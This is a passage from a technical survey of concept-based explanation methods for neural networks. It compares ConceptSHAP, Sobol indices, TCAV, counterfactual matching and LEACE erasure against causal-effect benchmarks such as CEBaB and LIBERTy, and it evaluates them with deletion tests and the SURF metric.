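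This makes sampling a less likely explanation for the gap in the film-review scores. Four concepts have only 16 subsets, so there was no need to sample. If the empty set scored zero, the constraint should also have made the scores add up to 0.97, but they add up to 0.90. Inconsistent training runs or a regression without the constraint could still explain the gap.

Permutation sampling, a simpler method, averages each concept's contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one observation for every concept. Orientation adds 1 in half of the orders and 0.2 in the rest, so its contributions have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of their average is 0.04 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 1,600.

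### What each score costs

The table compares how much work each method takes as the number of concepts grows. The figures are based on 1,000 random orders for sampled ConceptSHAP, N = 32 for the Sobol indices, and 1,000 photographs with one change per concept for CaCE.

| Method | Unit of work | 25 concepts | 53 concepts | 1,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ConceptSHAP | Subsets | 34 million | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰¹ |
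| Sampled ConceptSHAP | Subsets | 24,000 | 52,000 | 999,000 |
| Total Sobol indices | Runs of h per photograph | 832 | 1,728 | 32,032 |
| CaCE | Edited photographs | 25,000 | 53,000 | 1,000,000 |

The units require very different amounts of computation. To find the completeness of one subset, the analyst has to run r and h on a whole test set. For the 2,965 test photographs of animals, 52,000 subsets would take about 154 million runs, even without retraining r.

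Computing total Sobol indices for d concepts with the Jansen estimator takes N(d + 1) runs per photograph, so the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of concepts.

CaCE needs an edited version of each photograph for each concept change. A colour concept with ten values has 45 pairs of values, but nine edits per photograph are enough, because the original and its nine edits cover every pair. Editing usually takes the most compute, since a diffusion model runs many times to produce one image.

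The number of photographs needed to estimate CaCE depends on how much the effect varies between photographs. In Zablocki and colleagues' study, a receding hairline changed the label to "old" in 5% of the images and to "young" in 3%. These effects have a standard deviation of 0.28, so with 800 photographs the standard error would be one percentage point. The CaCE of 2% would then be only two standard errors from zero, even before accounting for any flaws in the edits.

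### How much the scores vary between runs

Researchers have studied this noise most closely for TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau trained concept vectors with different random examples for models that take images, text, tables, or images with text. The variance of the vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant, because some inputs had derivatives near zero whose signs changed with the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores.

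Schnoor and colleagues dispute this advice because splitting the examples makes each vector noisier. If a photograph's true derivative is one standard error above zero when the analyst uses all the examples, the estimated sign is right 84% of the time. Splitting the examples into four groups doubles the standard error of each estimate, so the sign is right only 69% of the time. The average score is steadier but closer to the neutral 0.5.

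Their alternative trains one vector on all the examples and replaces each yes-or-no sign with the probability that the true derivative is positive. An estimate of zero counts as 0.5, and one two standard errors above zero counts as 0.98. If the noise is normally distributed, a milder version has the same expected score as the average over several runs, and its variance is no larger. The two recommendations are compatible because averaging helps ordinary TCAV, while the smoother score makes averaging unnecessary.

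Much less is known about the other scores. Yeh and colleagues give no error bars for ConceptSHAP, although the scores of its top two concepts for film reviews differ by only 0.026. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate error bounds for Shapley effects from the same sample as the estimates, without running the model again. The method is for rare failures in engineering, so it would need some adaptation for concepts.

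Error bars for the final calculation would also leave out uncertainty in the concepts themselves. Fel and colleagues extracted concept vectors from different sets of 1,000 images and measured how much the vectors changed. On ResNet50, the change was 0.08 for clustering, 0.14 for CRAFT's factorisation and 0.38 for principal component analysis. Repeating the whole procedure, including the extraction of the concepts, would give error bars for a Sobol index or ConceptSHAP that include this uncertainty.

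### Dictionaries with thousands of concepts

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild each activation by combining a few vectors, often called features, from a large dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether features have the same effect when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. Li paired each feature with its closest available match in another dictionary, removed each from the vision model's activations, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

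At layer 11 of the vision model DINOv2, 70% of matched feature pairs passed with dictionaries of 3,072 features, and 41% passed with 6,144. At layer 6, with 6,144 features, only 12% passed. When Li shuffled the matches, none passed. Even among the 512 pairs at layer 6 with closely matching vectors, 208 failed. An importance score for a single feature may therefore depend heavily on the random seed.

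Checking this need not take much compute. Li also compared what the two features added to the activations at the layer, without running the rest of the model. This comparison correctly predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs in each of the three main settings.

ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices also take much more computation with large dictionaries. Integrated gradients scale better because each pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the concepts at once. An analyst could use them to choose a few hundred features and calculate Sobol indices only for those. The analyst should rank features by the average size of their effects, since averaging signed effects could eliminate features that raise the output in some images and lower it in others.

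## How well do concept scores match known causal effects?

To check a concept score against causal effects, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept. For *CEBaB*, crowdworkers created such pairs by rewriting 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (the food, service, ambiance or noise) was good, bad or unmentioned. For example, a review that praised the lobster but complained about a rude waiter might keep the praise and describe the waiter as friendly. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from one to five stars.

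Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model trained to predict star ratings, by 1.90 stars on average. The same change raised it by 1.42 stars for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. These averages are the CaCEs of the four concepts for this model. The benchmark tests whether an explanation method can predict the effect for each pair of original and rewritten reviews without seeing the rewritten one.

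One of the simplest methods in the comparison was also one of the best. It estimated the effect of better service by matching a review with another customer's review that rated the service as good and agreed on everything else, then taking the difference between the model's outputs for the two. Most of the published explanation methods in the comparison, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse.

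### Generating, matching and erasing

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rewrite a review, telling it which concept to change and which to hold fixed. They then ran the model being explained on the original and the rewritten review.

The error was measured with three distances. Suppose the true effect on the probabilities of three labels is −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and the estimate is −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The Euclidean distance between these two vectors is 0.14, and the difference between their lengths is 0.09. The cosine distance, which compares only their directions, is 0.06. It would be 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 for opposite ones. The average of the three distances is about 0.10.

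ChatGPT's counterfactuals had an average error of 0.30 across five explained models when the prompt included three examples. A much smaller model trained on human-written pairs did slightly better, at 0.28. The best method that didn't write new text had an error of 0.52.

That method was a form of matching, which searches existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals, but its accuracy depends on which texts are available. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the collection, the error of their matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Averaging over several matches also reduces the error, which was 0.46 with ten matches from the original collection.

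Matching also depends on how similarity is measured. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, to place a review close to its counterfactuals and far from reviews in which some other concept had changed. Matching with an encoder trained only to predict the star rating had an error of 0.66, no better than picking a random review with the right value of the concept, possibly because such an encoder places reviews with the same rating close together. It may match a four-star review with a friendly waiter to a four-star review with a rude waiter and better food. The model's outputs for the two would be similar, so the effect of service would look too small.

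Erasure changes the activations instead of the text. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that makes the average activation the same for every value of a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper proves that the averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The method first rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, then removes whatever correlates with the concept and undoes the rescaling.

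Erasing a concept can change a model's output less than making the concept absent would. Suppose an activation is 3 for medical posts that mention a fever and 1 for posts that don't, and half of the posts mention one. LEACE sets this activation to the average, 2, for every post. If the output depends linearly on the activation, erasing the concept from a post that mentions a fever changes the output only half as much as removing the fever would. If only a tenth of the posts mention a fever, the average is 1.2 and erasure produces 90% of the change.

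LEACE can also leave information about a concept behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a concept across a whole dataset from erasing it within each group of cases that share a label. For example, a fever might raise an activation among flu patients and lower it among sinusitis patients, so that the average is the same with or without a fever. LEACE would not change this activation, but a network that can tell the two diseases apart could still use it to detect a fever.

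### Order-faithfulness

Many importance scores aren't on the same scale as a causal effect, so the difference between the two means little. Gat and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. An explanation is order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger CaCE.

They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, and that any method based only on observed data fails it in some cases. To prove the second claim, they added a hidden common cause that reverses the true order of two effects without changing the observed data. The explanation stays the same, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. The first claim assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the correct output on average. Whether this holds for a language model's edits has to be tested.

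### A causal model that ends in a text

A human-written counterfactual is a guess about what the same customer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guess with an explicit causal model. The model's equations calculate each concept's value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from all the values, a few facts about an invented writer, and an outline.

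To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues set one concept to a new value, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and keep the noise, writer and outline the same. GPT-4o then generates the text again, always outputting the most probable next word so that this step adds no new randomness.

LIBERTy's reference effects are total effects, so they include the changes that one concept causes in others. In the model for job applications, for example, suppose a woman's education value is 1.4, which the model rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Being a man adds 0.4, so her male counterpart has 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's. His personal statement will therefore mention a higher degree than hers.

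| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7, such as age and department | 1,317 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CVs | Personal statement for a job | Three levels of suitability | 8, such as gender and education | 998 |

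Toker and colleagues based the causal models on published studies and statistics but don't claim that the causal models are accurate. They argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should describe what the model being explained has learned, even if that is false. Their argument seems right for comparing explanation methods.

The quality of the texts matters more. Thirteen annotators could find or infer 94% of the concept values on average, but only 85% in the CVs. GPT-4o also rewrites the whole text each time, so details other than the concept can change. In one of the paper's examples, the counterfactual version of a patient's post drops the mention of slight weakness but adds a sentence about how fulfilling the patient's work is. Any effect of that sentence counts as part of the effect of weakness. The effects of such unintended changes should partly cancel out in an average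 over many posts, but they make the individual effects noisier.

### Matching takes the lead

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They tested eight explanation methods, seven of them on individual effects. For each text, they compared pairs of concept changes and checked whether the explanation correctly ordered their effects on each label's probability. Order-faithfulness is the proportion of these comparisons that the explanation ordered correctly. If removing a fever lowers the probability of flu by 0.4 and removing a headache lowers it by 0.1, estimated drops of 0.2 and 0.05 are in the right order, even though they are half the true size.

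| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained DeBERTa encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
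| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

"Untrained" here means that the encoder had only general pretraining. The best-performing encoder was a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label. Toker and colleagues think it learned from this training which differences between texts matter for the task.

It also made the encoder very similar to DeBERTa, one of the models it had to explain. The error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities, so the method's lead is much smaller when the explained model is less like the encoder. On CEBaB, an encoder trained on the label had done no better than random matching. The two studies used different encoders and very different texts, and neither study explains the reversal, so this kind of matching may not perform best on a new dataset.

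### Why generated counterfactuals lost their lead

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favoured generated counterfactuals because its reference texts were also edits. People and language models both tend to change a few words and leave the rest, especially in short reviews, so on this view CEBaB tested how well a language model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from a causal model that the editing model has never seen. The matched texts come from the same process as the reference.

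In an earlier experiment, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit tweets to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job, and used these edits as the reference. ChatGPT's counterfactuals had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Generated counterfactuals have therefore done best on both benchmarks where the reference texts were edits.

The results fit less well with the idea that the editing model failed mainly because it didn't know how one concept affects the others. If that were the main reason, its counterfactuals should be best where concepts rarely affect each other. Yet they were worst on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. They were best on the violence data, where a nurse's gender can affect their licence, department and seniority, with an error of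 0.47 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58. Differences in writing may matter more, because the editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, revised an existing post, while GPT-4o wrote a new one.

Some of the disease results are also suspiciously low. For Llama 3.1, the order-faithfulness of generated counterfactuals was 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This could happen if many edits left Llama's output unchanged and the measure counted ties as errors.

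Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and chose one that told Gemini which concepts to hold fixed and which ones might change as a result. They call it the best of the four, but in their table it has an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54, which is worse than the 0.54 and 0.58 for a prompt labelled "Fix All". That label is confusing, because the prompt's printed wording allows related concepts to change. The "Fix All" prompt would still have done worse than matching with the trained encoder, which had an error of 0.28 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79 on the same CVs and models.

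### ConceptSHAP against CaCE

LIBERTy also tests ConceptSHAP directly. Toker and colleagues used ConceptSHAP only as a global score, so they compared its ranking of the concepts with a ranking by CaCE. To get the CaCE ranking, they summed the absolute CaCEs over all labels for each possible change to a concept, then averaged these sums over the changes. Global order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that are in the same order in an explanation's ranking as in the CaCE ranking. There are 21 pairs for seven concepts and 28 for eight, and on average half of the pairs in a random ranking are in the correct order.

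The paper reports average ConceptSHAP scores of 0.444 for violence, 0.333 for disease and 0.448 for CVs. Matching with the trained encoder averages 0.857, 0.877 and 0.783 across all five models, but Toker and colleagues ran ConceptSHAP only on DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen. The next table therefore uses those three models for every method. It lists ConceptSHAP's score for CVs as 0.46 because the three results in the paper don't average to the printed 0.448.

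| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the label | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Matching with an untrained DeBERTa encoder | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
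| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Across all nine combinations of dataset and model, ConceptSHAP ordered 88 of 210 pairs correctly, while matching with the trained encoder ordered 183 correctly. Random rankings would order 105 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the nine tests were independent. ConceptSHAP's result is below that average but still compatible with chance.

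The top of the ranking was no better. For DeBERTa on the disease data, the symptoms with the largest effects were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. ConceptSHAP's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. Only dizziness is in both lists, and choosing three of the seven symptoms at random would usually include one or two of the correct ones.

### Possible reasons for the mismatch

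ConceptSHAP measures recovered accuracy, which can differ from a concept's effect on the output, as Yeh and colleagues' test with added phrases had already shown. But a concept with a large effect usually carries a lot of information about the label, so one would expect rankings by ConceptSHAP and by effect to agree more often than by chance.

The results in *CEBaB* also suggest that accuracy is not the whole problem. Its version of ConceptSHAP replaced accuracy with the probability of each label, which gave a separate score for each review. The four concepts had a completeness above 0.9 in every model, so their vectors kept most of the information needed to predict the rating. Yet the scores were no closer to the true effects than random guesses in 28 of 36 comparisons across four models, three versions of the rating task and the three distances.

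The test also put ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage because the method doesn't take into account what a concept will change to. It therefore had to assign the same score whether a description of bad food was changed to good food or removed. For BERT, its scores tended to point away from the true effects. This may be because the scores measure what a concept contributes at its current value, while the effects measure how the model's output changes when that value changes.

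The concept vectors may also be part of the problem. Yeh and colleagues chose vectors that make completeness high, but Toker and colleagues used TCAV vectors, which require texts with and without the concept. It is unclear what such a vector should represent for age or department, since every nurse has an age and a department. Toker and colleagues left LEACE out of the violence and CV tests for a similar reason, but kept ConceptSHAP.

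Another possibility is a mistake in the code, which Toker and colleagues adapted from a third-party implementation of ConceptSHAP to use fixed vectors. Running the code on the red and green bars, whose exact scores are easy to calculate, would be a simple check.

Finally, the benchmark scores the methods against CaCE. Matching, generated counterfactuals and LEACE all estimate an effect by subtracting one output from another, which is also how the benchmark calculates the reference. ConceptSHAP is the only method compared here that was designed to measure something else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria for an explanation's faithfulness to a model can each rank explanations differently from the other two. A low score against CaCE therefore doesn't prove that ConceptSHAP fails at its own task. LIBERTy's use of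 total effects adds to the mismatch, because gender's total effect includes differences in education that ConceptSHAP would more naturally attribute to education.

ConceptSHAP had its lowest score on the disease data, where unsuitable vectors and the difference between total and direct effects can't explain the result. The vectors make sense there because a symptom can really be absent, and total and direct effects are nearly the same because few symptoms affect one another. The remaining possible explanations are the difference between accuracy and effect, the code, and bad luck with only three models.

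### Sensitivity and the missing test of Sobol indices

Toker and colleagues also used their counterfactuals to study the models themselves. They measured a model's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute individual effects over the labels, then averaging over texts and changes. Opposite effects can't cancel in this average, so it is closer to a total Sobol index than to CaCE.

They report that the two models without extra training were less sensitive to race, gender and age, and suggest that the models' developers trained them to be. On the CVs, for example, GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender was 0.208, compared with a true effect on the label of 0.369 in the causal model. Other results make this explanation less convincing. GPT-4o's sensitivity to professional certificates (0.227) was also well below their true effect (0.599), and on the violence data GPT-4o was more sensitive to race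 than any other model. Llama was about equally sensitive to all seven concepts in the violence data (0.208 to 0.227). Neither model had seen the rules that generated the labels, which may be enough to explain their lower sensitivity.

Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy tested Sobol indices, and no study appears to run CaCE, ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices on the same model. *FaCT* compares Sobol indices with another importance score on the same concepts, but it evaluates both by what happens when the concepts are removed, not by known causal effects.

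The missing comparison looks feasible. Jourdan and colleagues have calculated Sobol indices for text classifiers, and LIBERTy's disease data have labelled symptoms that can be absent. A researcher could use one set of concept vectors for both ConceptSHAP and the Sobol indices, then compare each ranking with CaCE and with the sensitivity scores. The sensitivity scores would be the fairer reference for the total Sobol index because both prevent cancellation.

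## Which ranking best predicts what happens when concepts are removed?

Several studies have tested Sobol indices by removing concepts inside a network instead of comparing the indices with known causal effects. In a deletion test, the researcher removes concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. The test requires only the network and the concept coefficients, not a causal model like LIBERTy's.

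To remove a concept, the researcher sets its coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining coefficients and runs the rest of the network. The outputs form a curve as the researcher removes more concepts. The usual summary is the area under this curve, which is roughly the average output, and a lower area means a better ranking. An insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and adds the concepts back, most important first, so a higher area is better.

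In the earlier picture, an engine, a human head and a pair of jeans contribute +3, −3 and +1 to the "chain saw" logit, which has no constant term.

| Order of removal | All three present | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, jeans, head | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Engine, head, jeans | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, engine, jeans | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

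The first ordering is the best possible. The engine and the head have the same total Sobol index, so ranking by that index could produce either of the other two orderings.

Adding the concepts in the order engine, jeans, head gives outputs of 0, 3, 4 and 1, and no order gives a higher average output. The two tests always agree when the output is a simple sum, because the output with only a group of concepts and the output without that group add up to a constant.

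Both tests use only the order of the scores. C-μFidelity, which Fel and colleagues adapted in 2023 from research on heatmaps, also uses their sizes. The researcher removes many random groups of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. In the example, removing the engine and the head lowers the output by 0, removing the engine and the jeans lowers it by 4, and removing the head and the jeans raises it by 2. The contributions add up to exactly these amounts, so their correlation is 1, compared with −0.19 for the Sobol indices.

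### Sobol indices against TCAV

When Fel and colleagues introduced CRAFT, they ran deletion and insertion tests on a ResNet50V2 classifier with ImageNet photographs. They ranked the same concepts by total Sobol index and by TCAV score. For each of five random seeds, they drew 100,000 images and measured how the logit of the predicted class changed.

The Sobol rankings gave steeper curves in both tests. They still did when the researchers replaced CRAFT's factorisation with principal component analysis or two other ways of finding concepts, so the advantage did not depend on one kind of concept vector.

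TCAV was the only competitor, though, and a fairly weak one for this test. It depends on the effect of a tiny step in the concept's direction, whereas the test removes the whole concept. Sobol indices come from weakening the same coefficients that the test later sets to zero. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a variance-based index is needed or whether any score based on weakening concepts would have done as well.

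### Concept scores as attribution methods

Fel and colleagues (2023) made a wider comparison possible by applying attribution methods to concept coefficients. These methods, which are usually used to make heatmaps, score each input of a function by its influence on the output. If the inputs are concept coefficients instead of pixels, the methods score concepts. TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's Sobol index are two of many such methods, and Fel and colleagues derived concept versions of seven more.

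They tested eight methods on ten ImageNet classes. For the last layer before the output, they could also prove which methods are optimal.

Each concept contributes separately to the logit at that layer, so removing a group of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. For any number n, removing the n concepts with the largest contributions lowers the logit the most. Any score that ranks concepts by contribution is therefore optimal for deletion, and also for insertion. The paper proves this with matroids, mathematical structures in which picking the best remaining item at each step gives the best total.

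The next table shows the methods applied to the chain-saw picture. Suppose the coefficients are 1 for the engine, 3 for the head and 0.25 for the jeans, and one unit of each adds 3, −1 and 4 to the logit, respectively.

| Method | What it calculates | Engine | Head | Jeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Derivative of the output with respect to the coefficient | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | Average derivative over noisy copies of the coefficients | 3 | −1 | 4 |
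| VarGrad | Variance of those derivatives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-Input | Derivative times coefficient | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average derivative as all coefficients grow from zero, times coefficient | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when one concept is absent | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| RISE | Average output under random masks that leave this concept at full strength | 2 | −1 | 1 |
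| Total Sobol index | Share of output variance that involves the concept | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all give the best order. RISE's scores differ from the other three methods' because its average also includes half of every other concept's contribution, but each score is still a constant plus half of the concept's own contribution. The four methods therefore also have a correlation of 1 on C-μFidelity.

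Saliency ranks the jeans first because it doesn't account for how little of that concept the picture contains. VarGrad can't rank the concepts, since the derivatives of a linear function never change. TCAV has a similar problem at this layer. The derivative along a concept vector is the same for every image, so each concept scores either 0 or 1, and all those that score 1 tie for first.

The Sobol index squares the contributions, which preserves their order if they are all positive. But it can rank a concept that counts against the class, such as the head, above concepts that support it. The signed version of the index would restore the best order here.

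The theorem covers a single logit at a single layer. It doesn't extend to tests that measure something else, such as those in *FACE*, which track accuracy as concepts are removed. The beagle's coat, for example, ranked first by logit but was irrelevant to the label.

It also doesn't hold at earlier layers, where concepts can interact. Suppose a network's output for "face" is the strength of the eyes or of the mouth, whichever is greater, plus 0.2 times the strength of a hat. All three have strength 1, so the output is 1.2. Removing only the eyes or only the mouth has no effect, so Occlusion ranks the hat first, and the outputs during deletion are 1.2, 1, 1 and 0. The eyes and the mouth each have a total Sobol index ten times that of the hat, so the Sobol ranking removes them first. The outputs are then 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0, which is the lowest average any order can give.

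Integrated Gradients has some empirical support for layers before the last. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) removed concepts at one layer of a vision model and measured the effect on a concept at a later layer. Integrated Gradients gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than the other attribution methods. Its insertion curves sometimes rose above the level reached with all the concepts present, because the concepts that strengthen the target go in before those that weaken it. The chain-saw logit likewise reaches 4 before the head brings it down to 1.

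### Contributions built into the network

These methods all estimate importance in a network that is already trained. *FaCT*, from October 2025, instead changes the network so that every concept has an exact contribution. Its layers have no constant terms, and each one multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. For a given image, the calculation from an intermediate layer to the logit is therefore a single weighted sum. A sparse autoencoder at the chosen layer converts the activations into concept coefficients, and the later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from those coefficients. The logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer.

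The researchers tested this on 50 random ImageNet classes, with eight images from each. They used adapted versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, and ranked the same concepts by contribution, saliency and total Sobol index. Removing concepts in order of contribution made both the logit and the accuracy fall fastest, and the difference from the other rankings was largest at the earlier layers.

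The Sobol index was at a disadvantage here. With so many concepts, the researchers had to use N = 4 instead of the usual 32, and even this took more than 32,000 runs per image. In a linear network with ordinary random masks, the numerator of an index would typically be wrong by about 60% with N = 4. So the test confirms that the index scales poorly to large sets of concepts, but it is weaker evidence of how a well-estimated index would rank them.

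The comparison also left out Occlusion, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients, three of the four methods that Fel and colleagues had proved optimal at the last layer. FaCT calculates a concept's contribution much as Gradient-Input does, by multiplying a weight by a coefficient, but it uses the layer's actual weights instead of a derivative. Contributions that sum exactly may still not exactly predict the effect of removing a concept, because the removal changes the weights that the network applies to the other concepts.

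Some of the steepest falls in accuracy occurred at an early layer, after the removal of just a few concepts that were active in every image. The researchers think these concepts represent the average activation, without which the autoencoder can't rebuild any image. When they protected these concepts from removal, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but the contributions still gave the best ranking. Without this check, much of the ranking's apparent success would have come from identifying concepts that are necessary for every prediction but don't help explain any particular one.

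FaCT's networks lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same networks without the autoencoder, so the method is practical for someone choosing a new network. However, it can't explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Objections to deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. Setting its coefficient to zero should remove all of the concept and nothing else, but research on heatmaps has shown that common replacement values do not guarantee this. Second, deletion can create activations unlike any that real images produce, and a non-linear network may respond to them unpredictably. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature by altering its behaviour on unnatural inputs.

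The second objection is strongest at early layers. If only a linear step remains after the layer, removing a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, even when the resulting activations are unusual. The objection still applies to tests that edit pixels, whichever layer the concepts come from.

Kumar and Ahuja also found that almost every method came with its own test. Ghorbani and colleagues covered ACE's concepts with grey, the MCD test filled the removed areas with plausible content, and the CRAFT test set coefficients to zero. Two of these tests measured accuracy and the third a logit, so their results aren't comparable.

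Deletion scores also depend on the network. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ran both tests on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of named concepts and then predict the label from those estimates. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, a basic model had an area under the curve of 0.062 for deletion and 0.652 for insertion. The SCBM-G variant had 0.008 and 0.108, so it was better on deletion but far worse on insertion. A model that is rarely right with only some of its concepts will have a low deletion curve however they are ranked. A fair comparison therefore tests different rankings of the same concepts in the same network, as FaCT does. In *ConEx* (2026), the competing methods use their own concept vectors, and some use TCAV scores because they have no scores for individual images. A difference between two of these methods could come from the vectors or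 from the scores.

Removing the concept from the photograph avoids the need to zero coefficients. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) did this and compared the change in a TCAV-based importance score with the fall in the probability of the class. The rank correlation of 0.66 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the original ranking would have predicted the fall, because the change in score can only be measured after the edit.

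### A test without deletion

SURF, the alternative that Kumar and Ahuja propose, compares the network's real outputs with those predicted by the weighted sum of concept coefficients described earlier, without changing the image or the activations. Its error in probabilities is the share of total probability that would have to move between classes to make the predicted outputs match the real ones.

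The random-concept check described earlier, which the completeness measure failed, also exposed a weakness in the test used for ICE, another method based on non-negative factorisation. That test gave a perfect result to an explanation with the right vectors but random importance scores, because it doesn't use the scores. SURF detected the difference (first three rows of the table). The other rows show real methods with five concepts per class, on the same ResNet-50 object classifier. HU-MCD is Grobrügge and colleagues' extension of MCD, and CDISCO finds concepts with a matrix decomposition related to principal component analysis.

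| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Average error in logits | Top label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Right vectors, random importance scores | 0.862 | 2.70 | 97.5% |
| Random vectors and scores | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
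| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as a random explanation on the first two measures, which use importance scores as weights in a sum. Neither Sobol indices nor ConceptSHAP scores were designed for that use, so these results don't show that the rankings are random. For example, the head in the chain-saw picture lowers the logit, but its Sobol index is positive, so the sum would predict that the head raises the logit even if the concept vectors were perfect. The right vectors with random scores have nearly the same error in probabilities as CRAFT, so unsuitable weights alone could explain a result like CRAFT's.

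A second task gave a similar result. Kumar and Ahuja tested the methods on a network that predicts whether a face has attributes such as a smile, and CRAFT's explanation was right only 19.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. CRAFT's coefficients and indices can't be negative, so their sum can't be either. If a negative logit means that an attribute is absent, CRAFT's explanation can never indicate absence.

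Kumar and Ahuja offer a different reason for the poor results. Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, but SURF is also computed from what those concepts predict for images of every other class. Engine and blade concepts may describe chain saws well and still be useless for explaining the "chain saw" logit for an image of a violin. MCD and HU-MCD have an advantage because of their extra directions and their remainder.

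SURF and deletion can also rank methods differently. HU-MCD did better than MCD on a deletion test, but on SURF it did better only when each method used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD had the lower error. But SURF works only at the final linear layer, where the effect of removing a concept is already predictable, so it can't replace deletion at earlier layers, where the case against deletion is strongest.

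### Whether deletion favours its own scores

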